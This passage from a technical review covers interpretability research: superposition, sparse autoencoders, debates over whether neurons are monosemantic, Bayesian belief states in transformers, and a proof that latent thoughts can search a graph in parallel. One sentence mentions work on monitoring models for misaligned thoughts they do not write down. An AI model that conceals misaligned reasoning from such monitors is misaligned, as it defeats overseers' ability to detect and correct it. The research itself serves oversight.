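A single feature gives a reading of $1 - 0.309 = 0.69$, with no false readings. Making the directions about 20% longer and setting the bias to −0.447 would raise this to 1. The error in the third row, where features 1 and 3 are both present, is more serious. They are not neighbours, so each reduces the other's reading to $1 - 0.809 - 0.309 = -0.118$, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, which leaves 0.31 after the bias. The output therefore shows only feature 2, which was absent from the input.

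How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is present 1% of the time, only about 2% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present half the time, the figure is 84%, and the network performs better when it gives each of the two most important features its own dimension. A latent thought that represents both "left" and "right" as open options needs two features present at once, which is when tight packing can fail. It would work only if training gave the competing options directions that do not cancel.

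A replication published with *Toy Models of Superposition* solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly and found a different failure. When both features are important and often present, the network can give them almost the same direction, with a weight of about $1/\sqrt{2}$ each. Both outputs then equal the average of the two features, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, so they don't indicate which feature was present.

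Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron, but they say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks. In their toy model, the experimenters decide what the features are and how often they occur, whereas both are unknown in a language model.

### Looking for the features of a language model

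The main tool for this search has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a model's hidden states. It works like the toy model turned inside out, expanding a vector into a longer list of feature strengths and then rebuilding the vector from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Training penalises both the error $|h - \hat{h}|^2$ and the sum of the strengths in $f$, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each hidden state from few active features. Each column of $W_d$ is a candidate feature direction.

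In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer, and extracted thousands of features that people found easier to describe than the neurons. In 2024 *Scaling Monosemanticity* extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers held it at a high value, the model generated descriptions of itself as the bridge. These results made feature superposition the standard picture of language models, because there were far more describable directions than dimensions, and changing at least some of those directions altered behaviour in the expected way.

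This account has since become less secure, because rebuilt hidden states turned out to be poor substitutes for the originals. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a residual stream made next-token prediction as bad as that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The autoencoder evidently leaves out information that is important to the model. The estimate is for a single layer, and tracing a computation from layer to layer would require inserting several autoencoders.

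Sparse autoencoders can also find describable features in untrained networks with random weights. The text itself may have a sparse structure that the random layers pass on, or the layers may introduce one, so sensible-looking features, like the findings of a probe, may not come from training. Interference is another source of error, because a feature can seem to promote an output only because its direction happens to overlap with that of another feature. In *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic researchers described a toy model they built to reproduce connections in *Towards Monosemanticity* that had looked like by-products of such overlap. The 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues devotes a section to documented failures of feature recovery and distinguishes six levels of claim that a researcher might make about a feature.

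In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) challenges the assumption behind this evidence, that a direction has a stable meaning. Hewitt quotes a 2024 statement of the assumption by Chris Olah of Anthropic, in which adding two feature vectors should represent both features together, and a vector's length should represent the feature's intensity, or perhaps the model's confidence in it. For example, if a text is probably about Monday, the Monday direction should appear at reduced strength.

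Hewitt trained steering vectors, which an experimenter adds to hidden states to change a model's behaviour, and found counterexamples to both parts. One vector steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. One objection is that Hewitt used optimisation to find these vectors, and a model might never produce them itself. Hewitt replies that vectors from sparse autoencoders are no more natural, and invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes the counterexamples. The objection still has some force, because the experiments show how a model responds to vectors added from outside, not which vectors it normally forms. Hewitt also grants that some directions may be linear. The second experiment is more worrying for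 latent reasoning, because a soft token is also a vector supplied from outside, and it is made by adding other vectors together.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Some features need more than one dimension. Hewitt cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, which takes up two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder that decomposes activations into separate directions may split the ring into seven unrelated features and lose the order of the days.

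Rings also affect how mixtures behave. On an ideal ring, neighbouring days are about 51° apart, so the average of Monday and Wednesday points in the same direction as Tuesday, with 62% of the length. Uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday would therefore look like a shorter Tuesday vector. The ring alone does not separate the two meanings, but a model could mark the uncertainty in other dimensions, or its later layers could treat short vectors differently from long ones.

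*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published by Anthropic researchers in October 2025, found geometric structure underlying how a language model performs a counting task. Vision models have similar features. According to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, the feature for a rabbit spans a few dimensions, with the ears in one part and the face in another. As a wolf walks in a video, the point that represents it moves with the animal.

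Multi-dimensional features are compatible with feature superposition, because planes can overlap slightly just as lines can. But they make features harder to count. If one ring accounts for seven directions, counting each direction separately overstates how many features the network represents.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that by December 2026 Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to decompose whole networks into a full list of features and towards work that could help with safety sooner, such as monitoring models for misaligned thoughts that they do not write down.

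### Computing with packed features

Storing features in overlapping directions has limited value if a network must unpack them all before using them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network could compute absolute values in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) developed a more general theory in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, using the logical AND of two features as the basic operation.

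If features $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute their AND as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. Computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues proved that a single layer can approximate all the pairwise ANDs of $m$ features with only $\tilde{O}(m^{2/3})$ neurons, even when the inputs are in superposition. For 1,000 features, $m^{2/3}$ is 100, although a working network would need more neurons because the $\tilde{O}$ notation leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

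A network can save neurons by using each one for many pairs of features. Each neuron can take in a random selection of features and become active when at least two of them are present. To check for a particular pair, the next step averages over all the neurons that take in both features. One of these neurons might be active because of a different pair, but most will not be when few features are present at a time.

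Each answer comes with a small error. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) sets out the standard that Hänni and colleagues use. A hidden state $a(x)$ represents a set of features to within $\varepsilon$ if each feature $f_k$ has a readout vector $r_k$ such that, for every input $x$,

$$|r_k \cdot a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon.$$

Uncorrected errors would build up across layers until they overwhelmed the signal, so Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. This lets a network of width $d$ imitate a sparse logical circuit of width $\tilde{O}(d^{1.5})$ and any depth polynomial in $d$.

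Adler and Shavit proved limits in the other direction. Their approach rests on how many parameters a network needs in order to specify what it computes. Consider a network that has to reorder $m'$ features. There are $m'!$ possible orders, and specifying one takes about $m' \log_2 m'$ bits. If each parameter holds a limited number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of $m' \log m'$ parameters. A layer that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ others has about $n^2$ parameters, so

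$$n^2 \gtrsim m' \log m', \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad m' \lesssim \frac{n^2}{\log n}.$$

Adler and Shavit also give constructions that come close to this limit by applying a threshold after each stage. The all-pairs result of Hänni and colleagues is consistent with the limit, even though it gets about half a million outputs from very few neurons. Computing every pair is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify which of many possible functions to compute.

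Ignoring constant factors, a network of width 10,000 built to Hänni and colleagues' design can imitate a circuit about a million wide, and Adler and Shavit's upper limit for that width is around ten million features. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with width, so a network can store vastly more features than it can use to compute new ones.

These theorems show what a network can do with carefully chosen weights, which training may not find. They also assume that features are sparse and either present or absent, so a threshold can remove noise by turning 0.9 back into 1 and 0.1 back into 0. But if a thought holds "left" at 0.48 and "right" at 0.45, the same threshold would set both to 0 or both to 1, erasing the intermediate values. The theory thus explains how a network could compute with many facts in one vector, but it doesn't guarantee that the values of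 competing candidates would survive the computation.

### The case for clean neurons

Much of the original evidence for feature superposition came from neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward layer. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is one possible explanation, because a network with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features. It also seemed to explain why the combinations were so strange. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out another possibility, that features could be at right angles to one another and still not line up with the neurons.

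The strongest challenge came in October 2026 from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition in 2020, in which a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata now considers this a misreading, on the grounds that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons to recover the car, but presents the essay's overall argument as a working hypothesis.

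Cammarata's most telling evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated features together for lack of room, because the smallest versions should then have mixed unrelated features the most.

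For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. These shares depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes many odd combinations to gradual growth during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

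A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations at each pass in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons let a judge model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though the comparison was with random text. The study found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest, but that some are polysemantic. This agrees with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

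*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases, although the inputs seem unrelated. The study found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. It also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact.

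Because of the words "at once", a neuron that does unrelated jobs in different texts could still pass this test. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* attributes much of the disagreement in the field to such differences in criteria. A neuron can count as having a single meaning either because it has one causal role or because it responds to a coherent set of inputs, and the "John" neuron has the first property without the second.

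In the reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) questions how far the sparsity result generalises, applying the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share under their rule rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the count includes a block that processes every token. The reply does not test whether each neuron has a single meaning, but it shows that a large model needs a great many neurons for every token even if each one does.

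### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Feature superposition could be common in the residual stream even if most neurons serve a single function. Linsefors (2026) takes this view of well-trained models close to full capacity in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that correcting the errors is probably not worth the resources it would take, so a network should use superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest.

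The structure of a transformer is another reason to expect a difference. A feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a feature with its own neuron isn't mixed with others at that step. The residual stream has no such units. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to a set of embeddings, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model. Since the individual coordinates have no special status, there is little reason to expect features to line up with them.

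Feed-forward layers also have far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as adding its activation $a_j$ times one fixed vector $v_j$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j.$$

Based on figures from inneratom-ai, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons across all its layers. They write into a residual stream with only 5,376 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap heavily. Even the 286,000 neurons needed for a typical token outnumber the dimensions by more than fifty to one. No decoder could recover all their separate activations from the sum of their output vectors.

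This does not prove that the stream holds more features than dimensions, because many neurons may write the same thing. Several could add "John", for instance, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The number of distinct meanings could therefore be much smaller than the number of neurons. The vocabulary is better evidence, because a model with 150,000 tokens and 5,120 dimensions has to distinguish about 29 tokens per dimension, and their directions cannot all be at right angles. But tokens share properties such as language and topic, and a model might build all of their vectors from a few thousand underlying features. A network can also merge related concepts instead of fitting in more features than dimensions, as Cammarata's small image models did when they ran short of room.

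Clean neurons and superposed features can coexist, as they do in the pentagon. Its two-dimensional hidden state holds five overlapping features, but each of its five outputs represents only one feature after the ReLU. Someone who examined only the outputs would therefore find no polysemantic units, even though no coordinate of the hidden state has a meaning of its own. Balsam likewise expects researchers to need one tool for multi-dimensional features in the residual stream and simpler methods for feed-forward layers. The latent thoughts that Coconut feeds back come from the residual stream, so even a complete catalogue of a model's neurons would not show how many features such a thought holds.

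## Evidence that ordinary language models hold several possibilities at once

A model that writes out its reasoning discards alternatives each time it samples a token, but it could still represent several of them during the forward pass before sampling. The clearest evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial sequences, because the experimenters know what the alternatives are and how likely each should be.

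### Probabilities for hidden causes

Suppose a machine prints a stream of As and Bs and has two hidden modes. In mode 1 it prints A 80% of the time, and in mode 2 only 20%. After each letter it has a 10% chance of switching modes. The best way to predict the stream is to track the probability of each mode given the letters so far, which is called a belief state.

The belief starts at 50% for each mode. If the first letter is A, mode 1 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and mode 2 a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so Bayes' rule gives mode 1 a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 80%. The machine may then switch modes, which lowers this to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. After the second letter and another possible switch, the probability is 84% if the letter is A and 43% if it is B. The 43% is below the initial 50% because the more recent letter is better evidence about the current mode.

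Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the whole update as one multiplication. The belief $\eta$ is a row of probabilities, and entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ of a table is the probability that a machine in state $i$ prints $x$ and moves to state $j$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}, \qquad T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}.$$

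The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Apart from this rescaling, the update is linear, so each mode contributes to the new belief independently of the others. To reason over a superposition of alternatives, a network must also treat each candidate separately.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to the correct belief for each input, and the mapped states formed the same fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. A map fitted after shuffling the beliefs among the inputs sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not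 an artefact of the fitting.

One vector therefore held probabilities for three competing alternatives. This meets the condition that the alternatives be present together, but not the conditions about how the network uses them. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the network does Bayesian updates with these representations.

### Whether this is only a spread of outputs

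One objection is that any predictor of uncertain text must spread its output probabilities, and even a table of letter frequencies does this without weighing hypotheses. In the three-state process, distances between beliefs also closely match distances between next-token predictions, so the fractal might be just the output distribution at an earlier stage of the calculation.

However, observers with different beliefs about a source can make the same prediction about its next output. Shai and colleagues describe a source that repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can be certain that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees "10" should consider the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. Both observers should give 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each, but only the second is unsure where the source is in its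 cycle, and their predictions for later digits should differ.

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer keeps such distinctions by training one on a process that generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network evidently kept information that it did not need to predict the next token.

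The researchers could read the model's full set of beliefs only by combining the hidden states of every layer. Coconut feeds back only the last layer's hidden state, and ordinary training does little to preserve distinctions there that do not affect the next token. A latent reasoning model would have to learn to keep them.

A stronger reply to the objection comes from work on how the beliefs arise. Bayesian updating proceeds one token at a time, whereas attention reads all the earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in small transformers computes an approximation. It starts from the belief an observer would have without any evidence, and adds a separate correction for each token $z_s$:

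$$P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - P(S_d)\big].$$

$S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$. For the two-mode machine, an A that has just appeared adds 0.24 to the probability of mode 1, and an A one step earlier adds 0.8 times as much. After two As, the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.192 = 0.932, whereas the exact belief is 0.835. After three As, the sum is 1.086, which is too large to be a probability. The feed-forward layer then has to correct these sums, and in the trained networks its output closely matched the exact beliefs.

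The theory also makes the less obvious prediction that, if the hidden state tends to change at every step, a token should count for a hypothesis at one position and against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one attention head should fail at this, while two should succeed by working in opposite directions. Piotrowski and colleagues observed both the failure and the success. Such a detailed match is hard to explain if the networks have merely learned to produce spread-out outputs.

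Attention builds the belief at each position from the tokens rather than by transforming the belief at the previous position. Latent reasoning would need to transform the previous belief, because a latent thought has no new token to supply evidence.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, provide the causal test that the earlier work lacked. They trained 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 parameters, on triplets of symbols that represent a cause and its two effects in random order. After one effect had appeared, they shifted the hidden state along the direction that encodes belief in the cause. If each effect matches its cause 80% of the time and $b$ is the belief that the cause is positive, the other effect should be positive with probability

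$$0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1 - b).$$

Raising $b$ from 0.8 to 0.9 should thus raise the prediction for the other effect from 0.68 to 0.74. In the experiments, changing the belief moved the predictions for the cause and the other effect together, approximately as Bayes' rule requires. However, a belief about two possibilities is a single number, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a network can follow several branches.

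*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when several independent hidden factors generate the text, transformers represent the belief about each factor in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. For five factors with three states each, storing separate beliefs takes 10 numbers, whereas storing a probability for every combination takes 242. But, as with Anna's and Ben's cities, separate beliefs cannot represent which possibilities go together.

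### Beliefs in more natural settings

The hidden causes of English text aren't fully known, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. While Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary-looking documents, Jerpelea nudged its hidden states in one of eight directions at every token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same from one token to the next, but sometimes changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone. A linear readout of this model's hidden states predicted the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the eight directions with an R² of 0.49. It picked the correct direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

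Much of this result may come from recognizing the current direction rather than weighing alternatives. A control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving round the ring still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents. Jerpelea attributes the difference of 0.08 to knowledge of which directions tend to follow which. The experiment included no intervention on the beliefs, so it can show only whether the candidates are present.

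*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B without any special training. Given a long list of numbers drawn from a bell curve, the model came to make predictions that matched the curve. Its hidden states for different averages lay along a smooth arc. When the average jumped from 300 to 700 partway through the list, the centre of the model's predictions moved quickly, but the spread of those predictions widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal.

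Sarfati and colleagues also moved hidden states in a straight line from the region for 300 towards the region for 700. Halfway along, the predictions were centred near 500 but much more spread out than the originals. Moving the states along the arc instead mostly kept the original spread. The straight-line midpoint is a mixture of two vectors, like a soft token, and the model clearly did not treat it as a normal belief in 500. The wide spread does not show whether the model treated the midpoint as "300 or 700" or as a vague belief about everything in between.

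In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for beliefs that no one had deliberately put there. Levinson grouped sparse autoencoder features and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Because such a shape can arise even if each feature covers only its own part of it, Levinson tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples.

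Only one of the five groups also had support from steering. It appears to encode whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Its steering score was 0.42, not far above the 0.36 of one randomly assembled control group. It passed the prediction test only near the corners of the triangle, where one alternative dominates, and failed in the interior, where a genuine mixture should matter most. Levinson presents the findings as preliminary, and they are weak evidence for a superposition of alternatives.

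*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between holding a belief and using it. Versions of Gemma-2 9B had to recommend one of three flights after seeing which flights a user had chosen before. One version had learned to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another had learned from the user's true choices. Probes recovered beliefs about the user's preferences from both, although more accurately from the first. They recovered almost nothing from the original model, which also performed near chance.

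The researchers then injected a different belief, such as a strong preference for cheap flights, across many tokens and eight layers. They scored how well the recommendations changed when they should and stayed the same otherwise. The version trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant scored 0.77. The version trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance, so its recommendations apparently depended little on the beliefs a probe could read. Even in the better version, a probe could still read beliefs in the upper layers, but changing them there had no effect.

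This is good causal evidence in a full-sized model, but it does not show that the model reasons over alternatives. The value of a flight in this task is a weighted sum of its features, such as price and duration, so the best recommendation depends only on the average weight of each feature under the model's belief. A model that held a single estimate of each weight, with no competing candidates, would recommend the same flights.

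### Several tasks from one prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of different tasks in one prompt, which left the intended task ambiguous. In one prompt, some examples gave the sums of two numbers in digits and others gave them in English, French or Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave one form of the answer a probability of 52% and the other three between 11% and 22% each. Xiong and colleagues describe the output as a weighted average over tasks:

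$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

All four answers express the same sum, so this example may involve less parallel computation than it seems to. In a more demanding test, three models were given two numbers and could copy the first, copy the second or add them. The models gave nearly all the probability to the three correct answers, and at least two answers typically received a substantial share. Since these answers differ in content, a model must have the information for more than one of them available when it produces its first token.

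The behaviour does not depend on training with mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on tasks that involve retrieving a character from a string, with examples of only one task in each training prompt. When they later mixed examples of two tasks equally in a prompt, the model gave each task's answer a probability of roughly 50%. They also proved that a seven-layer transformer with $K$ attention heads per layer can perform $K$ tasks in parallel and weight the results by how often each task occurs in the examples. In that construction, separate heads do the separate tasks, so one vector need not carry every calculation.

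Evidence about the vectors comes from task vectors, which are hidden states that encode the task a model has inferred. In Llama-3 8B, the vector for a mixed prompt lay between the vectors for the individual tasks, at a position that reflected the proportions of the examples. Xiong and colleagues then inserted weighted averages of two task vectors,

$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_1 + (1-\lambda) V_2,$$

into runs of the model on new queries. Both answers received probability, and their shares changed with $\lambda$.

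This experiment comes close to testing whether a model transforms a mixture into the corresponding mixture of results, and it shows that the mixed vector affects the output. The match was imperfect, because averaged vectors produced more irrelevant answers than mixed prompts did and the shares did not change in proportion to $\lambda$. The plotted probabilities are averages over 100 queries, so the experiment does not rule out that each query yielded a single candidate.

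Xiong and colleagues report that once the model has written its first token, it tends to continue with only one task, even if it held several beforehand. They call this "generation collapse" and suggest that keeping several tasks going might require new ways of generating text.

### Candidate rhymes and rival diagnoses

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used an interpretable replacement for parts of the model to trace which features influenced which others, then tested the results by intervening on the original model.

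Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The features for "rabbit" also influenced words earlier in the line than the rhyme, including "like", which sets up a comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model's next words changed to suit "habit". In another test, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Steering towards "green" in the carrot poem worked only at the line break, which suggests the planning happens there.

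Two rival candidates were present at one position, and removing one left the other to guide the line. A test of alternatives needs this kind of selective removal. However, this does not show that the model develops both candidates. It could work out a line for "rabbit", keep "habit" only as a fallback, and begin to work towards "habit" only after the researchers suppress "rabbit". The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, although their method may have missed some.

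The same research includes a similar medical example. The model read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and had to suggest one further symptom to ask about. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active together with weaker features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for other symptoms of the condition, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. Here too, the second candidate could change the answer, but the model need not have worked it out in parallel with the first.

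Newer studies have extended the rhyme experiments to other models, with mixed results. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call the Claude study qualitative and propose simpler methods that are easier to apply widely. They report that steering can change the rhyme a model goes on to write, or its answer to a question, across many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. Probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But swapping hidden states between runs showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

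The two results are compatible, because a steering vector can push a model towards a rhyme even if the model does not normally use what it encodes at that point. Both would also fit a model that plans a single rhyme, so "rabbit" and "habit" remain the more direct evidence on whether rival plans compete. The two results are more informative about how widely models plan ahead.

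## A proof that one vector can carry a parallel search

Researchers have found rival candidates in the hidden states of ordinary language models, but they have not shown that such a model works on several of them in parallel. The clearest account of how a network could do so is a proof in *Reasoning by Superposition*, by Zhu, Hao and colleagues. They specify the weights of a small transformer that searches a graph with latent thoughts, and show that it always finds the answer. They also train a network of the same depth on the task and look for the same mechanism in it.

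### Which of two places can be reached

A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. One node is reachable from another if a path along the edges leads to it. In Zhu and colleagues' version of the problem, the model receives a list of edges, a starting node called the root, and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable from the root. The model has to name the reachable destination.

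ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles from the paper that introduced Coconut, is the same task in words. Each puzzle gives statements about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a lorpus", and the model must decide which of two categories something belongs to. Each category is a node and each statement is an edge. Zhu and colleagues used puzzles that take three or four steps to solve and gave every node its own token. The average puzzle has about 23 nodes and 36 edges. A model that guesses gets half of the puzzles right.

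A written chain of thought names one node at a time. At each junction, the model must either identify the branch that leads to the destination, which requires an overview of the whole graph, or try one branch and backtrack if it fails. A model that could keep all the branches would only need to use the edges leaving the nodes it has already reached.

### How one thought becomes the next

The prompt gives each edge as three tokens: its source, its target and a marker that ends the edge. A question marker, the two candidates, a reasoning marker and the root follow the edges. The construction divides every vector into four areas, with one for content, two buffers for copied information, and one for position. A token starts with its embedding in the content area and nothing in the buffers. All the embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

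The first layer only copies tokens. Each edge marker attends to the two tokens before it and stores the source in its first buffer and the target in its second. The reasoning marker stores the two candidates in the same way. An attention head does this by attending a fixed number of positions back from the right kind of marker. Everywhere else, it attends to the first token of the prompt and discards that token's content.

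The second layer carries out the search by taking the inner product of the current thought with the source stored at each edge marker. This product is positive if the thought contains that source and 0 otherwise. The construction multiplies the products by a large constant before the softmax, so the thought divides nearly all its attention equally among the edges that leave the nodes it contains. Attention then retrieves the targets of those edges, and the residual stream adds them to the nodes already there. A single attention operation follows all these edges, whether the thought contains one node or ten.

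At this point the weights are uneven. There are also faint traces of other nodes, because a softmax never gives any position exactly zero attention. The feed-forward layer removes both defects with a threshold. It reads the coefficient $\lambda_v$ of each node $v$ and replaces it with

$$\sigma(\lambda_v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lambda_v \ge \varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

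Finally, the layer rescales the vector to length 1. Let $V_c$ be the set of nodes reachable from the root in at most $c$ steps, $|V_c|$ their number and $u_v$ the embedding of node $v$. The central lemma states that thought $c$ is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v.$$

The proof is by induction. Thought 0 is the embedding of the root, and each pass through the two layers turns the sum over $V_c$ into the sum over $V_{c+1}$.

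To get the answer, the software appends an answer marker. This marker copies the last thought in the first layer and attends to the stored candidates in the second. The reachable candidate is in both the thought and the stored candidates, so it gets a weight of 2, while the other candidate and every other node in the thought get a weight of 1. The model outputs the token with the largest weight.

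One fixed set of weights does this for every graph up to a chosen size, provided there are enough thoughts to cover the graph's diameter, the greatest number of steps needed to get from one node to another that it can reach. The construction also works with the two usual position encodings for transformers, so it doesn't need one tailored to the problem.

### Two steps through a small graph

In this example, the graph has root r and edges r→a, r→b, a→c and b→d. The candidates are c and z, and no edge leads to z. The table tracks each node's coefficient.

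| Stage | r | a | b | c | d | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After attention | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thought 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After attention | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Thought 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

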